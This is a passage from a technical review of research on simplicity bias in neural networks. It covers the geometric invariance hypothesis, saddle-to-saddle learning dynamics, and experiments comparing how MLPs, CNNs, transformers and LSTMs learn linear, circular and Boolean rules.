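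The hypothesis is a conjecture because the theorems cover only one instant in two simple kinds of network, and nobody has proved that the pattern continues. Movahedi and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "invariance" they mean a gradual effect, in which G changes less along directions with weaker initial responses. Strict invariance would conflict with the 2020 finding that ResNet-18 learns a linear rule along any direction once it has enough examples.

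The first test of the conjecture about early training used CIFAR-10 images regrouped into two classes, animals and non-animals, with 5,000 images of each. An MLP, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer were trained on these images, and Gᵗ was compared with the two candidate matrices, S and GSG. For the MLP, the two correlations were almost identical, as they should be if G is close to the identity. For the other three networks, Gᵗ correlated much more strongly with GSG than with S early in training. The pattern also held with random labels.

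The paper treats these correlations as significant because two random vectors with as many entries as an image would have a correlation of only about 0.02. That baseline is easy to exceed because none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so even unrelated ones can correlate strongly. In the two-dimensional case above, the correlation between G and the identity matrix is 0.71. The difference between S and GSG is better evidence than the size of either correlation.

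Movahedi and colleagues also looked for a rising correlation between Gᵗ and GSG near the start. The theorems can't explain such a rise, because subtracting a multiple of GSG from G can't increase G's correlation with GSG. Any rise must come from what the network learns afterwards, such as the second-order growth in the simple model.

Movahedi and colleagues tested the hypothesis about the rest of training in a second experiment. They generated Gaussian inputs with random labels, so the networks could only memorise. In one dataset, the inputs had covariance G and varied most along the favoured directions. In the other, they reversed the order of the eigenvalues so that the inputs varied most along the disfavoured directions. They measured how much Gᵗ had changed after each pass through the data and found that it changed very little on the reversed dataset.

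The two-dimensional case shows why. On reversed data, S is diag(0.01, 1), so 99% of the variance lies along the second direction. But GSG is diag(0.01, 0.0001), so the slope still changes 100 times faster along the first direction than along the second, and both changes are small.

This experiment also showed a limit of the hypothesis. When the researchers increased the number of examples for ResNet-18 from 10,000 to 100,000, the network no longer seemed to have difficulty fitting the reversed data. They suspected that the additional training steps were the cause, and the difficulty returned when they enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps constant. Their explanation is that a network far from its starting weights behaves according to some later Gᵗ instead of the original G.

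That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the hypothesis. Researchers can calculate G from the architecture alone, while a later Gᵗ depends on the training that the hypothesis is meant to predict. For long training runs, the conjecture needs an account of how far the favoured directions can drift.

In *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a different geometry, based on how a network's internal features change as its input moves. They find that very wide random networks start with a symmetric geometry and that training breaks the symmetry near decision boundaries. G averages over Gaussian inputs, many of them far from any training example, so this averaging could also hide such a change.

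### Linear, quadratic and sinusoidal labels

If the hypothesis is right, a network should have trouble with any rule that depends on a disfavoured direction, whatever the rule's shape. Movahedi and colleagues tested this by giving the CIFAR-10 photographs new labels. Each labelling used one direction u and one of three rules:

| Rule | Label | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | sign of x·u + b | one flat surface |
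| Quadratic | sign of (x·u)² + b | two parallel flat surfaces, if b is negative |
| Sinusoidal | sign of sin(x·u) + b | a series of parallel flat surfaces |

The experiments with the sinusoidal rule used images rescaled to a standard variance. The vector u was each eigenvector of GSG in turn, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer each trained until they classified all of their training images correctly.

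Test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue fell for all three rules. The effect was stronger for more complicated rules, which a network could learn only along directions with larger eigenvalues than a linear rule needed. Movahedi and colleagues attribute this difference to simplicity bias, because the geometric invariance hypothesis alone does not predict it. In their account, both tendencies make a complicated rule harder to learn along a direction with a small eigenvalue.

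Label noise makes the results on photographs hard to interpret for either tendency. To imitate mislabelled data, the researchers added noise to each image when they calculated its label, then trained the network on the image without the noise. The noise had 0.2 times the variance of the image channel and was equally strong in every direction, whereas photographs vary much less in some directions than in others. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1, but the photographs vary along u with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The noise along u has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it determines many of the labels. Even the best possible classifier could correctly predict only about 57% of the linear labels.

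Photographs hardly vary along many of the directions with small eigenvalues of GSG, so some of the fall in accuracy would occur with any network, including an MLP. The noise may also explain part of the sharper fall for complicated rules, because it changes labels near every threshold and those rules have more thresholds.

A follow-up experiment avoids most of this problem by using synthetic inputs:

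x = εαu + noise

Here α is a standard normal variable, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction perpendicular to u. If ε is close to 1, the inputs vary about equally in all directions, so any effect of direction has to come from the architecture. The MLP did equally well for every u. LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer did worse as u moved to directions with smaller eigenvalues, for all three rules. This is the best evidence that the 2020 finding extends beyond linear rules.

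These results can't show whether the effect is worse for more complicated rules, because ε varied with the rule. It was 0.9 for linear labels and 2.0 for quadratic ones. For sinusoidal labels, it was 2.1 for the MLP and LeNet and 5.0 for the other two networks. Increasing ε changes how far apart the classes are, and for the sinusoidal rule it also changes how many times the label alternates across the data.

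Movahedi and colleagues checked two other explanations. To test whether the effect requires far more weights than examples, they shrank LeNet until it had about 50,000 weights, the same as the number of examples. It still favoured the same directions. They also trained ResNet-18 with step sizes from 0.001 to 1. It generalised better with larger steps, but at every step size it did best along the early eigenvectors. Larger steps can move the weights further from their initial values, so this suggests that the effect on new examples outlasts the difficulty in fitting the training set.

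### A linear feature against a circular one

None of these datasets gave the network a choice between rules. To test the simplicity-bias conjecture directly, Movahedi and colleagues combined a linear feature with the two circles:

x = εyu₁ + r(cos φ u₂ + sin φ u₃) + noise

As in D(v), the first term shifts the example along u₁ according to its label. The second term puts it at a random angle φ on a circle whose radius r depends on the label. The noise fills the remaining directions. A network can solve the task with one threshold along u₁ or with a closed boundary between the circles.

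The linear rule needs one piece by Shah and colleagues' measure. A boundary that encloses the inner circle needs at least three, and three are enough if the outer circle's radius is more than twice the inner one's. The linear rule is therefore clearly the simpler one. The 2021 experiment used photographs whose complexity nobody had measured, so it was unclear which rule was simpler there.

The researchers kept the circles in the plane of two favoured directions and moved only the linear feature, from the first eigenvectors of G to the last. They then measured each network's accuracy on the linear and circular features separately.

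All four architectures, which included an MLP, convolutional networks and a transformer, relied on the linear feature when it lay along a favoured direction. Their accuracy was perfect on the linear feature and no better than chance on the circles, which is extreme simplicity bias.

What happened next depended on the architecture:

- **MLP:** it has no disfavoured directions, and so no reason to switch to the circles.
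- **LeNet:** it relied more and more on the circles as the linear feature moved to directions with weaker responses.
- **ResNet-18:** it made the same gradual switch, although it is much deeper than LeNet and has skip connections.
- **Vision transformer:** it also switched gradually, so the exception to the conjecture is not limited to convolutional networks.

The vision transformer, the most informative addition to the earlier experiments, applies the same weights to each patch of an image before comparing the patches with one another. Movahedi and colleagues found a repeating pattern in the average geometry of both the transformer and ResNet-18, while LeNet's average geometry was concentrated on pixels close to each other. All three networks share weights across an image, but the experiment does not show which component of the transformer causes its preference.

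Movahedi and colleagues conclude that the conjecture holds when the architecture responds about equally to both features, and can fail when it responds much less to the simple one. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because it tested equally favoured features only along strong directions, never with both the circles and the linear feature along weak ones. If weak directions hinder the learning of complicated rules more than simple ones, a network should go back to the linear feature when both features lie along weak directions, provided it can still learn either one.

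The experiment also does not establish that the networks could have learned the linear feature along the last eigenvectors. The results with a single rule suggest that this is hard for a network with limited data. The fourth-channel experiment left the same doubt, and training each network on the linear feature alone would address it in both cases. The results with circles do, however, rule out the possibility that the 2021 result depended on something peculiar to photographs.

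### Photographs and standard networks

For all experiments on real images, Movahedi and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from two of the networks. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples, and vision transformers include layer normalisation. They removed these layers because batch normalisation makes G depend on how much each patch of the training images varies, and they found this version of G too difficult to compute accurately.

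The altered networks were much less accurate than standard ones. ResNet-18 without normalisation reached 78.6% when trained on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images, while the ordinary ResNet-18 that Yu and colleagues trained on the full set reached 94.69%. Other differences in training may account for part of the gap. The hypothesis still needs testing on photographs with standard networks.

In 2020, a reviewer doubted that NADs affect which of CIFAR-10's own features a network uses. Two of the new experiments address this doubt. In the first, Movahedi and colleagues removed the directions along which the photographs varied most relative to the network's initial response. This reduced accuracy less than removing random directions that accounted for no more of the variation. The result fits the idea that these networks make little use of directions to which they respond weakly. But the removed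 directions might contain little useful information for any classifier, and the researchers did not report the same test for an MLP.

In the second experiment, they scaled each training image x to length 1, ranked the images by xᵀGx, and discarded those with the lowest scores. Trained on the top-scoring half, ResNet-18 reached 73.2%, compared with 71.8% on a random half. The advantage was at most about two percentage points for any network. The initial geometry seems to contain a little information about which images matter.

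The researchers' method of estimating G is also somewhat circular. The estimate depends on how widely the Gaussian inputs are spread, and they chose very small spreads, with standard deviations between 0.00001 and 0.001, because the resulting eigenvalues best matched the networks' accuracy in the synthetic experiment with three rules. They also used GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, because it gave more accurate estimates. The match in that experiment is therefore partly a result of tuning. A stricter test would choose the spread using some architectures and then predict the results for others.

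Movahedi and colleagues list several limitations of their work. Their theorems apply to simple models and become accurate only for large inputs and wide layers. Their experiments used networks with at most a few million weights and small image datasets, mostly with about 5,000 examples per class. They make no claims about foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) or large datasets. The theory also assumes the squared loss, while the experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

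## 2023 to 2026: definitions of simplicity that depend on the architecture

CNNs and vision transformers sometimes pass over a linear rule that would solve their task. The conjecture can survive this if a flat boundary is not always the simplest one for a given network. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a definition that would allow it. They measure a rule's complexity by the smallest number of units an architecture needs to express it. What counts as a unit depends on the architecture:

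| Architecture | Unit | A simpler rule has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fully connected network | hidden neuron | lower rank (it depends on fewer independent directions) |
| ReLU fully connected network | hidden neuron | fewer kinks, where the slope changes abruptly |
| CNN | filter, also called a kernel | fewer filters |
| Attention-based model | attention head | fewer heads |

An attention head is the part of a transformer that computes how much each position in the input draws on the others. The theory explains why networks that start with very small weights often learn in stages, adding about one unit at a time.

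### A narrow network inside a wide one

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero. It may still make errors, because one unit is not enough for the task. Now add a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. The new unit's response is zero, so changing only its outgoing weights has no effect. Changing only its incoming weights has no effect either, because its outgoing weights are zero.

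Changing both together can usually reduce the loss. The narrow network's solution therefore becomes a saddle point of the wider one, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that any solution where a narrow network's training stops has such a copy in every wider network of the same kind.

They also prove that some weight patterns persist during training. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and could be replaced by a single unit. If two ReLU units have proportional weights, those weights stay proportional, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. The network's effective width is the number of units left after merging the redundant ones.

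These results suggest how learning in stages could work. Very small starting weights put the network near the saddle where every unit is zero. If it leaves along a path of effective width one, it approaches a one-unit solution and slows down, because that solution is also a saddle. Small deviations then grow until a second effective unit appears. The loss curve has long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

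### Two singular values

The theory is most explicit for a linear network with one hidden layer. Let Σ be the average of yxᵀ over the training data, which records how strongly each output correlates with each input. Its singular values s₁, s₂, … measure the strength of separate input-output patterns. While the network's output is close to zero, a unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v changes at the rates

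v̇ = Σu, u̇ = Σᵀv

The part of a unit's weights that matches pattern k therefore grows like e^(sₖt).

With singular values of 2 and 1, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and starting weights of size 10⁻⁶, the stronger pattern reaches a size of about 1 at t ≈ 7, when the weaker one has grown only to about 0.001. The network learns the weaker pattern around t ≈ 14. The squared error that a linear rule can remove starts at 2² + 1² = 5, drops to 1 around t = 7, stays there for a while, and drops to 0 around t = 14.

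During the first drop, every hidden unit aligns with the same pattern, so a thousand units act as one. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the strongest pattern reaches order 1 in size, the others are of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the size of the starting weights. With singular values of 2 and 1.9, the weaker pattern would already have a size of about 0.5, so the two stages would merge.

Attention heads separate because of random differences between them, so the stages don't require patterns of different strength in the data. In a simplified attention model without softmax, the usual normalising step, early growth is quadratic. The simplest such equation is v̇ = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.005, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller is still below 0.01. The 2026 conference version by Zhang and colleagues adds that stages caused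 by the data lead to low-rank weights, while stages caused by the starting weights lead to sparse ones.

This difference led to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all singular values equal removed the intermediate plateaus from a linear network but not from linear attention. Adding units hardly affected the linear network, whereas adding heads shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

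### What is proved, and what removes the stages

The results about copied solutions and persistent weight patterns apply to both shallow and deep networks, but the growth calculations cover only two-layer networks near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues use heuristic arguments and simulations to support the claim that training then moves from saddle to saddle. According to their literature review, the whole sequence has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, which process each input coordinate separately.

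Stages can disappear for several reasons. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and large enough ones generally remove them. Tanh networks begin like linear ones, but their units do not stay redundant, so the theory doesn't predict later stages. A linear network with a single output has one singular value, so it learns everything in one step. This last case matters for the conjecture because a two-class classifier often has one output.

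*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves a similar result for deep fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and one output. If the target combines several nonlinear features, the network starts to learn them together. During this phase, their relative weights depend on the target and the inputs.

They also calculate how long the first plateau lasts. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε, the others start at ordinary size, and Γ is the length of the average of yx. The time to leave the saddle is of order

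1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and 1/(Γε^(r−2)) for r ≥ 3

Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore roughly doubles the wait with two such layers and makes it 100 times longer with three. The total number of layers changes only the constants. Experiments closely matched these formulas.

The optimiser can remove the stages too. Dragutinović and colleagues show that a simplified version of Muon learns all the heads of a linear attention model at once, while gradient descent learns them one by one. To test whether this affects the final solution, they trained a linear network with seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, seven output channels and a shared middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers for the other pairs, and its middle layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task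 requires. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on most of the rest, and its middle layer had a much higher effective rank.

In that experiment, learning in stages produced a simpler final network, though the theory of saddles does not guarantee this in general. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses final solutions more directly and proves that trained ReLU networks collapse to a small effective width under much weaker assumptions about the data than earlier proofs needed.

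### Does counting filters explain the CNNs' choice?

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the 2021 experiment in which CNNs classified photographs and ignored a linear feature along a late NAD. One can apply their theory to it, but the result is an inference, not one of their findings.

One of their examples is promising. The input has four pixels, and each filter is applied to the first two and then the last two, with a separate output weight for each position. The linear rule with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) needs one filter, (1, 1), with output weights 1 and −1. The rule (1, 1, −1, 1) needs two filters, because its halves, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are not multiples of each other. Both rules have flat boundaries, so counting linear pieces can't distinguish them.

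With a ReLU after the filter, one filter can also produce a bent boundary, such as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄) = 1

Counting filters can therefore rank a bent boundary as simpler than a flat one, which is what a defence of the conjecture needs.

The argument fails, however, if a linear CNN pools by averaging each filter's responses over all positions. Any set of filters is then equivalent to one filter, their weighted sum, so every linear rule that the network can express needs exactly one filter. In the three-pixel network from the first section, the directions (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) each need one filter, although the average squared slope is three times as large along the first. The number of filters therefore does not reflect the weak response that defines a late NAD.

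The theory's growth rates do reflect it. If a two-layer version of that network learns from D(v), the relevant correlation, between the label and the pooled image, has strength ε√(vᵀCv), where ε is now the signal size and C is the gradient covariance of the original three-pixel network. The strength is 0.87ε for (1, 2, 1), 0.5ε for (−1, 0, 1) and zero for (1, −1, 1). Starting from tiny weights, the network would take about 1.7 times as long to learn the rule along (−1, 0, 1) as the one along (1, 2, 1).

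So the theory explains the order in which this small CNN would learn linear rules by speed rather than the number of units. This fits the proposal that the photographs reduced the loss before the 2021 CNNs had learned the linear channel. But the theory provides no growth rate for recognising photographs with a deep network, and standard networks don't start from the tiny weights it assumes, so it can't predict that the CNNs would learn to recognise the photographs first.

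### Transformers and LSTMs on Boolean functions

Researchers have compared architectures more directly on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. A common measure of complexity here is sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the answer:

S(f) = P(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

Low sensitivity means that the decision boundary separates few pairs of neighbouring inputs. The parity function, which tests whether the number of ones is odd, has the maximum sensitivity of 1. Parity of 4 bits out of 40 has a sensitivity of 4/40 = 0.1.

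A function can have low sensitivity without having a flat boundary. A majority vote over 40 bits has a flat boundary and a sensitivity of about 0.125. Parity of 4 of those bits is less sensitive, but no flat boundary can compute it.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. They trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Because the labels followed no rule, the function each network learned reflected its own bias. Both types of network became more sensitive to changes in their input as they trained, but the transformers fitted the data with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did.

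They then trained the networks on 30,000 examples of each parity task:

| Task | Sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | struggled to fit the data or generalise | generalised well |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 0.1 | generalised well | fitted the training data, near chance on new strings |

On the 4-bit task, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on new strings when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

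These results are weaker evidence for a general simplicity bias than the table suggests. Transformers and LSTMs performed about the same on related tasks with strings of varying length. On real sentiment data, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues also say that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity, and that they don't know why the LSTMs overfit.

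### When noise makes the wrong rule simpler

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) added noise to a network's training inputs. They computed each label from a clean bit string, flipped some of the string's bits at random and trained the network on the altered string. They then tested on clean strings whether the network had learned the original rule.

The transformers did much better than the LSTMs on majority votes over a few bits. With modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, each with its own starting weights and training settings. But parity, and majority over an odd number of bits, are special because the original rule is also the best way to predict labels from noisy inputs. For most functions, a different rule predicts better, and it is usually less sensitive than the original.

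The function AND, which returns 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, shows why. Suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. When the noisy input is 11, the chance that the clean input was also 11 is 0.7² = 0.49, so 0 is the better guess even then. On the noisy data, always answering 0 is right 75% of the time, while AND is right 74.5% of the time. Minimising training error therefore slightly favours the constant rule, and so does a preference for simplicity.

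Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random functions of this kind, each depending on a few of the input bits. The transformers predicted labels from noisy strings almost as well as possible but usually failed to learn the original rule. The failures were worse when the best rule for noisy data was much less sensitive than the original one. However, the original rule also tended to be less accurate on noisy data in those cases, which could explain the failures without any simplicity bias.

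To separate the two explanations, they constructed a task where the original rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on the noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule, while the LSTMs memorised the training set. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity let the transformers learn the original rule, but only when the term's weight was within a narrow range. This experiment is the closest Boolean counterpart to those with two sufficient rules, and it supports the conjecture for transformers if low sensitivity is the measure of simplicity.

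### Transformers and MLPs on parity

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with MLPs. Each feature was a string of d bits, and the label was the parity of half the bits. Longer strings made the feature harder to learn. Paren varied each feature's length, how often it gave the right label, and the number of training examples.

With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both architectures reliably learned features of up to 16 bits. Ten times as much data raised the MLP's limit to 22 bits. With the same number of steps, the transformer got worse. These are its accuracies on an 18-bit feature:

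| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, steps increased with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer could not fit even its training data. It learned the feature perfectly when given more steps, so the architecture can represent the feature but learns it slowly. Slow learning of this kind could mislead any experiment that infers a network's preference from the rule it has learned after a fixed number of steps.

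The transformer's accuracy fell less than the MLP's when some labels were wrong, but more when the feature was longer. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

But the two networks differed in much more than architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It read the bits as a sequence of tokens, while the MLP received them as one vector. The transformer also used a lower learning rate, along with weight decay and dropout, which the MLP lacked. Both discourage memorisation, so they could account for some of the transformer's resistance to wrong labels. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some tasks and fail on others, and says the comparison is not a head-to-head evaluation.

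In one of Paren's experiments, networks could use five short features that each gave the right label 60% of the time, or one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, MLPs and transformers both fitted nearly all of the training data but mostly failed to use the reliable feature when it had ten or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was impossible, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse. The MLPs' failure therefore depended on the amount of data as well as the complexity of the reliable feature.

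### Do one transformer's biases suit every task?

Defining simplicity for transformers in general means assuming that they share the same biases. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these biases depend on design details. Using the method from their 2025 work on activation functions, they tuned the main nonlinear functions of a small transformer for one task at a time, then trained new networks with the tuned functions fixed.

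On toy tasks such as addition, copying and matching parentheses, the tuned designs often learned faster, generalised better and varied less between random starts than a standard transformer. For example, they learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast. Most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred better.

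A transformer's biases depend on its nonlinear functions as well as its use of attention. The number of units needed to compute a rule can also depend on the function inside each unit, so this measure of the rule's complexity is defined only for a fully specified network.

### Is the definition circular?

Giving each architecture its own measure of simplicity again risks making the conjecture true by definition, as the two parity tasks show. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a two-state machine can compute the parity of all the bits by reading them in order, while sparse parity needs more states. For the kinds of circuit that theorists use to model transformers, sparse parity is easier. Each architecture did well on the task that suits it, so the claim that networks learn what is simple for them fits both results, but it could also have fitted the opposite results.

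Gunasekar and colleagues avoided this problem for linear CNNs by deriving a preference for few frequencies from the architecture. A definition based on the number of units could also avoid it, if researchers measure that number separately from the choice they want to predict. For the 2021 experiment, researchers could train progressively narrower versions of ResNet-18 on the photographs alone and on the linear channel alone, and record the fewest filters that suffice for each. Scimeca and colleagues used a similar measure for colour and shape. The definition would predict that the network switches to the photographs at the NAD where the linear rule starts to need more filters than the photographs do. A similar test that counts attention heads could check whether the definition explains why vision transformers switched from a linear feature to circles.

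Another option is to define complexity from the data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, generated imitations of a text collection, each preserving only interactions among up to a set number of tokens. A transformer trained on the real text stopped improving on the simplest imitations after about 60 passes through the data but kept improving on those with interactions among more tokens. The number of interacting tokens doesn't depend on the network, so the experiment could have contradicted the claim that transformers learn simple patterns first.

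*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of its input. The paper proves that, for long enough inputs, essentially every randomly initialised transformer computes a function with at least one input where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. FIRST has no such input, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer.

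This is a risky prediction, because FIRST has a flat boundary and very low average sensitivity, and it counts as extremely simple under most other definitions. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that transformers learned rules depending on a single bit almost perfectly on strings of up to 700 bits, with some of the labels wrong. Both results can be right, because the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A decisive test would require predicting the input length at which learning should start to fail.
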